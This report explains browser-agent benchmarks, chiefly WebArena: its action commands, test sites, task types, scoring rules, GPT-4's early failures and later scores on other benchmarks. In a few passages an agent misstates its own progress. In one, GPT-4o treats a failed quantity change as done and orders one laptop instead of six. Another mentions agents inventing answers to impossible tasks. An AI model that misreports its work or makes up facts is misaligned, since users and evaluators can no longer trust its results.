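WebArena's `type` command presses Enter by default, which can cause errors in a field that suggests towns as the agent types. Depending on the site, Enter might submit the form with no town selected or accept the first suggestion, which may be the wrong town. To avoid this, the model has to set `press_enter_after` to 0, so it must recognise the kind of field before seeing how it responds.

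### Other controls that don't fit

**Drop-down lists** come in two kinds that can look almost identical in the tree. For a standard HTML `<select>`, the browser draws the open list itself, outside the page's layout. The options have IDs in the printed text, but Playwright can't click them, so the agent must use `select_option`. For a list built from generic elements, `select_option` fails and the agent has to click. BrowserGym's sample prompt more or less tells the model to try one action and then the other. Chrome's built-in agent requires the option's exact `value` in the HTML, including capitals. This value may be a code such as "NZ" when the page shows "New Zealand".

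**Dragging** is impossible with WebArena's commands, since none of them holds the mouse button down. BrowserGym's `drag_and_drop` takes two element IDs, so it can move a card onto a named column but can't drop it between two other cards, because the gap has no ID.

**Sliders** have the same difficulty, because "$40" on a price slider isn't an element. The agent can use the keyboard instead, but that may take too many steps. On a slider from $0 to $200, a click by ID lands in the middle, at $100, and each press of the left arrow might lower the price by $1. Reaching $40 would then take 60 presses, and WebArena allows only 30 steps for the whole task. Page Down moves many sliders in larger jumps, but the model may not try it.

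**Hovering menus** open when the mouse is over them and close when it leaves. The agent has to hover over the heading, read the new observation and click an item before doing anything else with the mouse. MiniWoB++'s JavaScript clicks don't move the mouse, so they never open these menus.

**Rich text editors**, the kind with buttons for bold and italics, often keep their own copy of the document in a script. Text that appears on the screen may be missing from that copy if the agent inserted it in a way the editor didn't detect. To make one word bold, the agent also has to select it with a drag or a series of key combinations. According to a comment in its source code, Chrome's built-in agent can type only ASCII characters "for now", which rules out the é in "café".

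**File uploads** open an operating system window that isn't part of the page, so the accessibility tree doesn't include it and the agent can't click anything in it. BrowserGym's `upload_file` passes the file to the page directly, but WebArena has no equivalent.

**Keyboard focus** determines where key presses go. WebArena's `press` doesn't name an element, so if a newsletter pop-up has focus, Ctrl+A selects the text in the pop-up. BrowserGym's `press` focuses the given element first. Even then, a fake button such as "Save for later" may not respond to Enter.

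### Rejected actions

A harness can reject a command for quite different reasons, and the right response depends on which one it was.

| Reason | Example | What the agent can try |
|---|---|---|
| malformed command | `click [Add to Cart]` | use the number |
| ID not found | a script has replaced the button | find the new ID |
| hidden | the link is inside a closed menu | open the menu |
| disabled | "Place order" before the customer accepts the terms | tick the box |
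| read-only | a date field that only its calendar can change | use the calendar |
| click intercepted | a banner covers the button | close the banner |
| wrong type | `select_option` on a custom list | click the list |
| option missing | "Large" where the shop lists "L" | copy the listed option |

Chrome's built-in agent has separate codes for many of these, and another for an element that has changed since the agent last observed the page. It returns a short English explanation with each error. Tools differ in what they treat as an error. Appium, an automation tool used mainly for mobile apps, reports an element outside the window as "not interactable", whereas Playwright would scroll to it and click.

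An action reported as a failure may also have partly succeeded. Chrome's agent may type half of an address before something goes wrong, and then report the whole action as a failure. If the model retried by adding the full address to the existing text, the first half would appear in the field twice.

BrowserGym catches these errors, so the attempt continues. The next observation contains the new page and the message from the last action. Without the message, a rejected click can look like a successful one, as it would in the shop with no cart counter.

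The original WebArena harness is stricter and ends the attempt after three invalid commands in a row, or if the model repeats the same action more than three times on an unchanged observation. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that an agent in either situation would probably fail anyway.

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues describe two attempts at the same WorkArena task from 2024, both with BrowserGym's standard agent. The agent had to order six laptops with certain software, including Adobe Acrobat. In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet clicked the Acrobat checkbox, but the click failed because the checkbox's label was in front of it, as the error message showed. The model found the label's ID in the tree, clicked the label instead, and completed the order.

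GPT-4o needed to change the quantity in a drop-down list showing 1. It clicked the option "6" instead of using `select_option`, and the action failed. The agent was set to show the model its last error, but at the next step GPT-4o reasoned that the quantity was now six, although the line for the quantity presumably still contained `value='1'`. It moved on to the software and ended up ordering one laptop instead of six.

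## WebArena: the test sites, the scoring and the first results

WebArena, which Zhou and colleagues released in July 2023, tests browsing agents on working websites and scores them mostly on the result of each attempt. Earlier benchmarks such as MiniWoB++ let an agent act freely, but only on small artificial pages. Mind2Web used recordings of real websites, so an agent could visit only saved pages. It also compared the agent's actions with a person's, which penalised an agent for reaching the right result by another route.

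### The sites

Zhou and colleagues went through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories and chose four kinds of site for WebArena: shops, forums, software development sites and content management systems. For each kind, they set up open-source software and filled it with data, mostly from real sites. The content management system is the back office of an online store, where the owner edits products, runs sales reports and deletes reviews.

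| Site | Software | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| shop | Adobe Magento | about 90,000 products in over 300 categories |
| forum | Postmill, which resembles Reddit | 95 communities, 127,390 posts, 661,781 users |
| software development | GitLab | 300 code repositories, over 1,000 accounts that have contributed code |
| store management | Magento's admin portal | Magento's own sample data |
| map | OpenStreetMap | the northeastern United States |
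| encyclopedia | Kiwix | an offline copy of English Wikipedia |

WebArena also includes a calculator, a scratchpad for notes, and the user manuals for GitLab and the store software. Zhou and colleagues hand-picked many forum communities about northeastern cities so that some tasks could combine the forum with the map.

The agent uses an account with a history on each of the four main sites. In the shop, it is a customer with more than 35 orders over two years. On GitLab, it maintains several popular projects and a few private ones. In the store's back office, it is the owner and can change anything. The harness logs the agent in with a saved cookie, so no attempt fails at the login page.

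Each site comes as a Docker image, a package containing everything the site needs to run, including its database. To undo an agent's changes, the tester deletes the running copy and starts a new one from the image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. ServiceNow's *Environments* lists image sizes of 117 GB for the shop, 107 GB for the forum, 155 GB for GitLab and 19.9 GB for the store's back office, or about 400 GB in total, not counting the map and Wikipedia.

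In their code repository, Zhou and colleagues tell testers to reset the sites after running all 812 tasks, so changes made during one task can still be there when the next one starts. If an agent deletes the wrong review early on, a later question about that review may no longer have its original answer. Many tasks only require reading information, which limits the problem, but two agents may still face different sites by task 500.

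### The tasks

Zhou and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves, with ChatGPT for inspiration. They wanted instructions that take more than one or two actions, so "click the science subreddit" was too simple, but posting a greeting there was acceptable. They wrote each instruction as a template with blanks, such as "create a `{{site1}}` account identical to my `{{site2}}` one". The 241 templates produced 812 tasks, a little over three per template.

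The tasks fall into three types. Information-seeking tasks require an answer in words, such as "When was the last time I bought shampoo", which the agent has to find in the customer's order history. Site navigation tasks end at a particular page, such as the one for the ergonomic chair with the best rating. Content and configuration tasks change something on the site, such as deleting all the reviews from "the scammer Yoke".

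The shop, the store's back office and GitLab each account for 22–23% of the tasks, and the map and the forum for about 13% each. The remaining 5.9%, or 48 tasks, involve more than one site. In one of the more ambitious tasks, the agent has to plan a driving route around all of Pittsburgh's art museums, starting from Carnegie Mellon University. It has to find the museums on Wikipedia, look up each one on the map, work out a short route, and write the order into a file in a particular GitLab repository.

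Some tasks are deliberately impossible. "Tell me the contact number of OneStopShop" has no correct answer because the shop doesn't list a phone number. Others require a permission that the account lacks or a function that the site doesn't have. The right response is "N/A" or an equivalent, and an agent that makes up a phone number fails. The published version has 36 of these tasks and 776 feasible ones. An agent that answered "N/A" to everything without opening a page would score 4.4%, which is a useful baseline for the early results.

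### How WebArena scores an attempt

When the task is a question, the harness can compare the agent's answer with a reference answer in three ways. Two people worked out each reference answer separately, and a third decided when they disagreed.

`exact_match` requires the agent's answer to be identical to the reference answer. In one task in the store's back office, the agent must name the customer with the most cancellations, and the reference answer is "Samantha Jones". Under the strict definition, an agent that answers "The customer is Samantha Jones" fails.

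`must_include` requires the agent's answer to contain the reference answer. When asked for the name and email address that go with the phone number 8015551212, the agent has to mention both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com", in any wording. An answer with only the name fails. But an answer that listed every customer in the store with their email addresses would pass, since it contains both strings. Zhou and colleagues knew that they were checking for right facts more than they were ruling out wrong ones. ServiceNow later dropped this kind of matching in *WebArena-Verified*, its corrected version of the benchmark.

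`fuzzy_match` uses a language model to judge whether the agent's answer means the same thing as the reference. One task is to compare the walking and driving times from the AMC Waterfront cinema to Randyland, an art site in Pittsburgh, and the references are "Walking: 2h58min" and "Driving: 21min". An agent might write "2 hours 58 minutes on foot, 21 minutes by car", which is correct but contains neither string. If the agent swapped the two times, a search for the numbers alone would pass the answer, but a competent model should reject it.

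The first preprint used GPT-3.5 as the judge and asked it, yes or no, whether the reference answer followed from the agent's answer. The published version uses GPT-4, with a prompt to mark the answer as a teacher would mark a student's work, and only "correct" earns a point, not "partially correct". Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of GPT-4's judgements by hand and agreed with 39. GPT-4 judges answers in 82 tasks. In 49 of them the answer is a date or a length of time, so GPT-4 only has to recognise different ways of writing it, and it made no mistakes in a separate test of 1,800 such comparisons. For the other 33 tasks, the 40 hand-checked judgements are the only evidence of its accuracy.

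For the other two types of task, a short program inspects what the agent did. It runs a locator, which fetches the relevant content through a database query, the site's API, or a script on the page, and then looks for required text in that content. One forum task is to post the question "whether I need a car in NYC". The program finds the agent's latest post and makes two `must_include` comparisons. The post's address must contain `/f/nyc`, which marks the forum's New York community, and its text must contain the question in exactly those words. The agent can pass whether it reached the form through a menu or by typing the address. But it would fail if it wrote "Do I need a car in New York?", even though that is a better title for a post. The check also ignores side effects, so an agent that first posted the question in a Boston community and left it there would still pass.

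For some navigation tasks, the scoring program only compares the agent's final URL with the expected one. For "Checkout merge requests assigned to me", the agent has to end on GitLab's list of merge requests (proposed code changes), filtered to the username `byteblaze`.

A task can use more than one kind of check. According to OpenJarvis' *webchorearena_scorer*, the documentation for a tool that runs WebArena's original checks, the harness multiplies the results:

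$$r = r_{\text{answer}} \times r_{\text{address}} \times r_{\text{page}}$$

A single failed check makes the total zero. An agent that fills in nine fields of a product form correctly and gets the tenth wrong can score the same as one that never opened the form. This makes the success rate easy to interpret, but it doesn't show how close a failed attempt came.

### The baseline agent

Zhou and colleagues' main agent used GPT-4 (`gpt-4-0613`, the June 2023 version). They also tested GPT-3.5 and, in the published version of the paper, Google's `text-bison-001`. All the agents read the accessibility tree with element IDs and chose from the twelve commands.

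The prompt starts with a description of the job, the list of commands, and a few rules based on mistakes in early trials, such as "You should only issue one action at a time." Two demonstrations follow, each covering a single step. In one, the model answers the fax machine question immediately because the price is on the page. In the other, it types a search for restaurants into the map. Neither shows the model scrolling, going back or recovering from a mistake.

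The prompt's only record of earlier steps is the previous action, so the policy is narrower than the general one for browsing agents:

$$a_t \sim \pi(a \mid I,\; o_t,\; a_{t-1})$$

The model doesn't get the pages it has already visited or its own earlier reasoning. For the museum route, Wikipedia's list of museums is no longer in the prompt once the agent moves to the map. To use the list again, the agent has to return to the Wikipedia tab or write the names in the scratchpad before leaving it.

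The "reasoning" version of the agent writes a few sentences about the page before giving its command, and the "direct" version gives only the command. Here is a successful attempt by GPT-4 with reasoning, for the instruction "Tell me the status of my latest order and when will it arrive":

1. It needs the account page, so it issues `click [1256]`.
2. The account page has a link to past orders, so it issues `click [4165]`.
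3. The latest order is at the top of the table, so it opens the details with `click [6342]`.
4. The page gives the order's status as "Canceled" and has no delivery date. The model issues `stop [The order is canceled and will not arrive.]`.

The short memory does no harm here, since each page links to the next and the last page contains everything needed for the answer.

The example code in Zhou and colleagues' repository limits the tree to the viewport and sets the window to 1280 by 720 pixels. The harness may shorten the text further, since a modified copy of the run script on the code-hosting site OpenI cuts each observation to 1,920 tokens by default. If the original experiments used the same limit, the model would have missed the end of a crowded page even when that part was on the screen.

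An attempt ends when the model issues `stop`, reaches 30 steps, or exceeds the harness's limit on invalid commands or on repeating an action on an unchanged page. If the harness can't interpret a command, it adds an error message to the next observation so the model can correct the format.

Zhou and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to 1.0. This is high for a task with one right answer, but they had noticed agents giving up early and hoped more randomness would lead to more exploration. At this setting, the same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next.

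### 10.59%, then 14.41%

In the first preprint, GPT-4 completed 86 of the 812 tasks (10.59%) when it wrote out its reasoning. GPT-3.5 completed 7.38% with written reasoning and 7.14% without it, a difference of about two tasks.

The published version gives 14.41% for GPT-4, and several things had changed by then. In October 2023, Zhou and colleagues rechecked the whole set of tasks, corrected mistakes in the answers and checks, and reran the agents with better prompts. GPT-4 had also replaced GPT-3.5 as the judge. The largest identifiable cause, however, was the removal of one sentence from the prompt. It told the model to answer "N/A" if it believed that the task was impossible. Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-4 with and without this hint:

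| GPT-4 with reasoning, published version | Feasible tasks completed | Impossible tasks recognised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| with the hint | 67 of 776 | 28 of 36 | 95 of 812 (11.70%) |
| without the hint | 101 of 776 | 16 of 36 | 117 of 812 (14.41%) |

With the hint still in place, GPT-4's total rose from 86 tasks in the preprint to 95. The nine extra tasks may be due to the corrections and new prompts, or to chance, since the sampling temperature makes results vary between runs. Removing the hint raised the total by another 22, to 117, because GPT-4 completed 34 more feasible tasks, an increase of half, but recognised 12 fewer impossible ones.

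This raises the success rate because there are over twenty times as many feasible tasks as impossible ones. It may not be an improvement for users, depending on what the agent does instead of answering "N/A". A customer would probably prefer an agent that gives up too easily to one that invents the shop's phone number. The totals also make the first agent look more capable than it was, since 28 of its 95 successes with the hint (29%) were impossible tasks that it correctly declined.

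Five students did far better, completing 78.24% (133) of the 170 tasks they attempted. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about six percentage points either way. Zhou and colleagues caution that people with other backgrounds might score differently, since many tasks need specialist knowledge, such as what a merge request is. Still, the students' score became the usual point of comparison for agents. The best agent had reached 71.6% by March 2026, according to Steel.dev's *Web navigation benchmark*.

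The early agents were also inconsistent. In the first preprint, of the 41 templates on which at least one attempt succeeded, GPT-4 completed every task from only one. This is partly because tasks from the same template can differ in difficulty. GPT-4 could "fork" (make a personal copy of) a project called metaseq on GitLab, but failed when asked to fork all of Facebook's repositories. The random sampling probably contributed too.

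### Where GPT-4 went wrong

Zhou and colleagues read logs of GPT-4's attempts and described three common kinds of failure. In a log that contains the accessibility tree, a line the model overlooked is easier to spot than a line it needed but that the tree lacked, so this method may undercount failures caused by the tree itself. The logs that WebArena later released show a screenshot beside each tree, so others can check whether anything was missing.

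In the first preprint, GPT-4 failed most often by declaring feasible tasks impossible. It did this on 428 of them, or 54.9%, which accounts for nearly three fifths of all its failures. In the Facebook task, for example, GPT-4 searched GitLab for "Facebook". The tree of the results page had a link named `Projects 0`, another named `Users 1`, and a message in a heading that no projects matched. GitLab shows matching projects by default, and Facebook's account was one click away, under "Users". GPT-4 concluded that there was nothing to fork and stopped.

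The tree included the line `Users 1` with a working ID, so it didn't cause this failure. The harness was partly responsible, since its prompt offered "N/A" as an answer, and GPT-4 completed more feasible tasks after Zhou and colleagues removed that hint. But it completed only 34 more, far fewer than the 428 it had given up on. The two figures come from different runs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Even if GPT-4 had found Facebook's account, it would still have had to fork every repository there within the 30 steps. The larger cause was probably the model, which treated one empty list as proof that what it was looking for didn't exist.

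GPT-4 also tended to use the first relevant information it found. In one task, the agent must find the best-selling product of 2022 in the store's back office. The home page lists best-sellers based on recent purchases, so the agent has to generate a separate report to get the figures for 2022. GPT-4 took its answer from the home page instead.

This failure is almost entirely due to the model. The correct figures were available through ordinary links and forms, and the prompt gave no reason to stop at the home page. The site's layout makes the mistake easy, and a hurried person could make it too. A screenshot of the home page would have shown the same list, so using one instead of the tree wouldn't have helped.

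In the third case, the agent repeated itself. It had to search for "DMV area", the region around Washington, D.C., and typed the words into the search box. The next tree included the result:

```
[2430] searchbox 'Search query'
    [5172] StaticText 'DMV area'
```

GPT-4 kept issuing `type [2430] [DMV area]` until it ran out of steps, even though the text in the search box and the previous action, both included in the prompt, showed that it had already typed the words. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 often ignored the previous action in other attempts too.

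The tree was accurate, so the repetition came from the model. The harness made it worse by showing the model only one previous action, which hid the column of identical commands that would have been the clearest evidence of a loop. The harness also let the loop continue, although its rule against repeated actions should have ended the attempt after a few steps. Zhou and colleagues don't explain why the rule didn't end it. Perhaps some small part of the page changed each time, so the observations never counted as the same. The copy of the script on OpenI has a stricter rule for typing, which ends the attempt once the model has typed the same text into the same element three times, even if it did other things in between.

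Zhou and colleagues suspected that these habits came from how OpenAI trained its models. GPT-4 had learned largely from conversations, where the right response usually depends on what the user has just written and there is nothing to explore. Small differences in wording also matter less in a conversation than on a web page, where one extra line can mean a search box is already full. They didn't test this hypothesis. It fits the Facebook and "DMV area" cases well enough, but so does the simpler explanation that GPT-4 wasn't yet good at following a task through several pages with almost no record of what it had done.

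## Later benchmarks and what agents score now

Few WebArena tasks depend on pictures, each site has a single design, and the tester controls every site. Later benchmarks add images, business software, live websites and redesigns. WebArena is still in use, and its best published score rose from 14.41% in 2023 to over 70% in 2026. Much of that rise came from better harnesses.

### What the later benchmarks add

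VisualWebArena (2024) reuses WebArena's shop and forum, adds a classified ads site, and has 910 tasks that depend on images. About a quarter of the tasks include a picture in the instruction, such as a photo of a product to find. The accessibility tree alone gives an agent little help with images, since a line like `img 'Image'` doesn't include the colour of a lamp. The scoring programs work like WebArena's, with extra checks that compare images or ask a vision model about them.

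WorkArena (2024) has 33 kinds of office task on the ServiceNow platform, including filling in forms, filtering and sorting lists, and ordering equipment from a catalogue. Varying the values in the instructions gives 19,912 possible tasks. Programs check the outcome, for example by looking for the new record in the platform's database.

WebVoyager (2024) has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. Testers can't query these sites' databases to check the result, so people or a language model judge each attempt from screenshots and the agent's answer. Online-Mind2Web (2025) is similar but spreads 300 tasks over 136 live sites, which makes it harder for builders to tune an agent to a few layouts.

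In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) study how site redesigns affect agents. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different eras of the web. An early design may have its search box at the bottom of the page, while a recent one may hide the search behind an icon and open an advert over the products. All six designs use the same data and the same 231 goals, so differences in score between them come from the design. This gives 1,386 tasks in total. Programs score the tasks, and people complete 97.1% of the test tasks.

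Ishmam and Marino tested only small open models. Qwen-3 VL 8B, which accepts text or images, scored between 19.4% and 27.5% on the six designs when it read the accessibility tree. With screenshots that had numbers over the elements, it scored between 2.6% and 21.4%. Training on a single design made agents less robust to other designs. After the text model Qwen-3 4B was trained on recordings of the oldest design, it scored 23.0% on that design, but its score on the fifth, which represents today's web, fell from 18.8% to 9.7%.

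*WebArena-Pro* again uses sites that the tester hosts. It has 20 applications, compared with WebArena's handful, and adds audio and video. The best result is 37.0%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with a limit of 50 steps.

| Benchmark | Sites | Tasks | What it adds | Who or what scores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 3, self-hosted | 910 | images | programs, some using a vision model |
| WorkArena | ServiceNow platform | 33 kinds | business forms and lists | programs |
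| WebVoyager | 15, live | 643 | real websites | people or a model |
| Online-Mind2Web | 136, live | 300 | many more real websites | people or a model |
| TimeWarp | 3, self-hosted, in 6 designs | 1,386 | redesigns | programs |
| WebArena-Pro | 20, self-hosted | 300 | more applications, audio, video | task-specific evaluation |

### WebArena scores since 2023

Steel.dev's list of published WebArena results had 49 entries as of 27 May 2026. Kwon and Lee give scores for plain agents, which read the tree in BrowserGym and choose one action at a time. The selection below draws on both sources.

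| Reported | Model | Harness | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (`gpt-4-0613`) | WebArena's own | 14.41% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | BrowserGym | 23.5% |
| 2024 | a GPT-4 model | AgentOccam-Judge | 45.7% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | Operator | 58.1% |
| December 2025 | GPT-4o | WebOperator | 54.6% |
| February 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | on-screen browsing without extra tools | 58.9% |
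| 2026 | GPT-5.1 | BrowserGym, tree only | 45.2% |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | BrowserGym, tree only | 40.4% |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | WebTactix | 74.3% |

GPT-4o's WebArena scores show how much the harness can contribute. The model completed 13.05% of the tasks with WebArena's original harness and the hint about impossible tasks in the prompt. It reached 31.5% in the setup Lù and Reddy (2026) used, 40.6% in Kwon and Lee's run of AgentOccam, and 54.6% in WebOperator. These runs may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but a fourfold difference is far too large for that to be the main reason.

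Training can also make up for a model's small size. Lù and Reddy had Gemini 3 Pro produce 3,000 example trajectories and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the 2,322 that passed a quality check. The trained model scored 41.5% on WebArena, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 36.0% under the same protocol.

### A plain agent and a search system with the same model

DeepSeek-V3.2 has two scores in the table, 34 points apart, and it read the accessibility tree in both cases. *WebTactix* describes a system that turns the instruction into a list of conditions, such as a price range or a number of items, then tries several actions from the current page in parallel, each in its own tab. A planning agent summarises each new page and proposes the next moves, and a decision agent picks the page to continue from. The system keeps the other pages in a queue so it can return to one if its first choice fails.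 A plain agent that follows the wrong link has to recognise the mistake and find its own way back.

| Site | DeepSeek-V3.2, plain agent | DeepSeek-V3.2 in WebTactix |
|---|---|---|
| shop | 30.7% | 74.7% |
| store management | 51.1% | 79.0% |
| forum | 58.5% | 86.4% |
| GitLab | 40.4% | 68.6% |
| map | 21.1% | 72.5% |
| all tasks | 40.4% | 74.3% |

The two runs differ in more than the search. Kwon and Lee turned off the thinking mode of open models where they could, which probably lowered DeepSeek's score. They also sent map tasks to the live OpenStreetMap service, whose routes and search results may no longer match WebArena's reference answers. This may account for part of the 51-point gap on map tasks. But the gap is also large on the other four sites, so the extra planning and the ability to back out of mistakes probably matter a great deal.

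Parallel search suits a test site that the tester can reset. On a real shopping site, all the tabs usually share one account and one cart, so two branches that each try "Add to Cart" could add the same lamp twice. Parallel search also requires many more model calls than a plain agent makes.

WebTactix completed 594 of the 812 tasks, which is 73.2% rather than 74.3%. The higher figure leaves out 13 tasks whose runs had no valid evaluation, eight of them on GitLab. On tasks that involve more than one site, WebTactix completed 26 of 48, or 54.2%.

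OpAgent, at 71.6%, and ColorBrowserAgent, at 71.2%, follow closely in Steel.dev's list. *OpAgent* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a web agent that improves through reinforcement learning on live websites. Its developers argue that training on fixed recordings leaves an agent unprepared for pages that respond differently from the recorded ones. Steel.dev lists both systems without an underlying model, so neither score measures a particular model on its own.

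### Scores that don't use the same test

The number of tasks and the judge also vary between papers. *Web$hell* (2026) covers 789 of the 812 tasks in WebArena-Verified, ServiceNow's corrected version of WebArena, because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 was no longer available to download. OpenAI has retired the GPT-4 model that scored free-form answers in WebArena's published version, so Kwon and Lee used GPT-4o. *Surfer 2* (2025) instead uses a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. It also helps its agent with prompts for each category of site, which a plain agent doesn't get.

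A newer model can therefore score lower than an older one. WebArena-Lite is a 165-task subset of WebArena that researchers use to save time. Kwon and Lee's plain agent completed 48.5% of it with GPT-5.1 and up to 30 steps. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the later GPT-5.5 with a harness that kept a written memory and allowed at most 25 steps. The best score from the automatic checker was 30.9%. Because the step limit, page format and extra memory prompts all differed, the lower score is not good evidence that GPT-5.5 is worse at browsing.

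The newest models are mostly evaluated on other tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* gives 67.3% on WebArena-Verified for an agent that used both the DOM and screenshots, against 65.4% for GPT-5.2. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported no WebArena score. It gave 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests work across a whole desktop computer and awards partial credit, and 91.5% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, against 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave no success rate on "the Mind2Web benchmark", but reported that Astra with an updated harness finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as the previous setup. GPT-5.1's 45.2% is the best plain-agent score that Kwon and Lee report, but it is weak evidence of what a plain agent could do with Astra.

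Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 80.0% on a set of 100 live-web tasks, 12 points ahead of GPT-5.5. Browser Use, which makes both the benchmark and the harness, reported the result in *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*. The run cost $580.87, or almost six dollars per task.

### What WebArena-Verified repaired

WebArena's checks can reject correct work and accept incomplete work. ServiceNow audited all 812 tasks to create WebArena-Verified, clarifying ambiguous instructions and repairing checks that didn't match the instructions. It also replaced the searches for matching text and the language-model judge with comparisons that give the same result every time.

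ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* illustrates the new format with a request for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The agent returns a structured list and might write the first month as "Jan", "January" or "january". The checker converts the names to one form and the counts to numbers before comparing them with the reference. A simple text search could reject "Jan" because it isn't "January", and could accept 15 for May, where the right count is 5, because 15 contains a 5.

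The agent must also state whether it retrieved information, navigated to a page, or changed something. Some of the original checks covered only the page where the agent finished, so an agent could pass by opening the right report without giving the requested figure. That now counts as a failure. For impossible tasks, error codes replace "N/A", so the agent has to distinguish between something that doesn't exist and something its account has no permission to do.

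ServiceNow scores actions by recording the traffic between the browser and the site. If the task is to open the to-do list on GitLab, the checker looks in this record for a visit to `/dashboard/todos`. For tasks that change data, it checks the state of the site's backend. The record doesn't depend on where a button or a piece of text sits on the page, and anyone can score it again later without running the websites. Each result includes a checksum for the tasks and another for the scoring code, so anyone can check whether two teams used the same test.

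For the one baseline agent in the audit, the repairs reduced false negatives, meaning successes that the checker marked as failures, by about 11%. This is a percentage of those errors, not a rise in the success rate. For example, if the old checks had wrongly failed 60 attempts, an 11% reduction would correct about seven of them, adding less than one percentage point to the success rate on 812 tasks.

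Gan and colleagues found a larger problem when they reviewed GPT-5.5's attempts on WebArena-Lite by hand. In each of four setups, the original checker had missed 9 to 14 successes out of 165 tasks, which lowered the score by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The best setup rose from 51 successes to 63, or 38.2%. Typical causes were a correct answer in the wrong format and a change on the site that the final check missed. However, they reviewed only the attempts that the checker had failed, so any failures it had wrongly passed still count as successes.

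WebArena-Verified also has a "Hard" subset for cheaper testing, which exists in two sizes. The December 2025 workshop paper describes 137 tasks, which cut the cost of a full run by 83%. The software that ServiceNow released on the Python Package Index in January 2026 has 258. A score on "WebArena-Verified Hard" is hard to interpret without the number of tasks or the software version.

### Live websites and generous judges

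Scores on live sites also vary for other reasons. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) had two people examine each of WebVoyager's 643 tasks and compared how different teams had run them.

| Agent | Tasks counted | Who or what judged | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, with screenshots | 643 | people and a model | 57% |
| Agent-E | 643 | people | 73.2% |
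| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | a model | 85.8% |
| Operator | some removed, number unknown | unknown | 87% |
| Browser Use | 588 | a model, then people for the failures | 89% |

More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates that have since passed. Teams replace these dates with new ones, but a date eight months ahead takes more clicks in a calendar than a date next week. One task asks the agent to "book" a hotel, although its writers only wanted the agent to find one. Roughly 15% of tasks hardly need a browser because a model may already know the answer, such as the men's 100 metres record. An agent that gets stuck on the intended site can often find the answer through a search engine.

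Some teams also made the test easier. Browser Use removed 55 tasks as "impossible", though Akkil and colleagues consider many of them merely difficult. Skyvern changed a task that asked for a five-star recipe to ask for one with at least 4.5 stars. Browser Use had people recheck failures and unclear cases but not successes, the same one-sided review that Gan and colleagues used. According to research that Akkil and colleagues cite, the automatic judges for WebVoyager disagree with people on 20–40% of attempts, while the leading agents may be only a few points apart.

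Akkil and colleagues wrote a revised set of 535 tasks. Each task names the site to use, has its dates set when the test starts, and comes with written criteria for success. Their human judges agreed 95.9% of the time. Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, against the 87% that OpenAI had reported for the original benchmark. Inflation in the earlier score may not explain the whole difference, because Akkil and colleagues had replaced easy tasks with harder ones and now counted an answer from the wrong site as a failure. Several of them work for Emergence AI, which develops the competing Agent-E. Operator's success rate on the revised tasks varied widely by site, from 100% on Apple's to 35% on Booking.com.

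Scores on Online-Mind2Web also vary widely. Princeton University's leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*, lists results for models in two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser Use. GPT-5 scored 42.33% in SeeAct, the highest result on the board, and 32.00% in Browser Use. No model exceeded 40% in Browser Use, less than half the score Browser Use had reported on WebVoyager. The Princeton team has since paused updates, so the board has none of the 2026 models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on the same benchmark using only screenshots.

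GPT-5.4 is newer than every model on Princeton's leaderboard, so much of the jump from 42% to 93% is probably real progress. But changing the harness alone changed GPT-5's score by ten points, and a more lenient judge could add several more. Tests on controlled sites avoid most of these problems, but they leave out the faults of real networks. Success rates drop considerably when *WAREX* simulates such faults.

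### How much of a difference is chance

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that someone might give an agent, so part of any score is luck. If an agent completes a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, the standard error of its score is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a score near 50% on all 812 WebArena tasks, the standard error is 1.75 points, so the interval is ±3.4 points. At the same score, the interval is ±7.6 points on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, ±8.4 on the 137-task version of the Hard subset, and ±6.1 on the 258-task version.

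The order of the leading WebArena agents is therefore uncertain. OpAgent leads ColorBrowserAgent by 0.4 points, or about three tasks, and each score has an interval of ±3.1 points. WebTactix leads OpAgent by about 13 tasks if all 812 count, which is still too few to show which is better. The 1.9-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 on WebArena-Verified is also too small to rank them. But chance couldn't plausibly explain WebTactix's lead of more than 30 points over the plain DeepSeek agent.

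Results for single sites are much less certain. Akkil and colleagues gave Operator 35 tasks on Booking.com, so its score of 35% there could easily be 16 points too high or too low.

The formula also makes WebArena scores look more precise than they are, because the benchmark's 812 tasks come from only 241 templates. An agent that can't find the sales report will probably fail every task that needs it. A standard correction multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average number of tasks per template, about 3.4, and $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a template are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all passes or all failures). For a score near 50%, the interval widens from ±3.4 points to about ±5.1 if $\rho$ is 0.5, and to ±6.3 if it is 1. GPT-4 passes some tasks and fails others from the same template, which suggests that the true value is below 1. ServiceNow's reports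 for WebArena-Verified include 95% intervals and average the results within each template before averaging across templates, so every template counts equally.

None of these intervals covers the variation between repeated runs of the same agent. Ishmam and Marino average three runs for this reason, but many published scores come from a single run.

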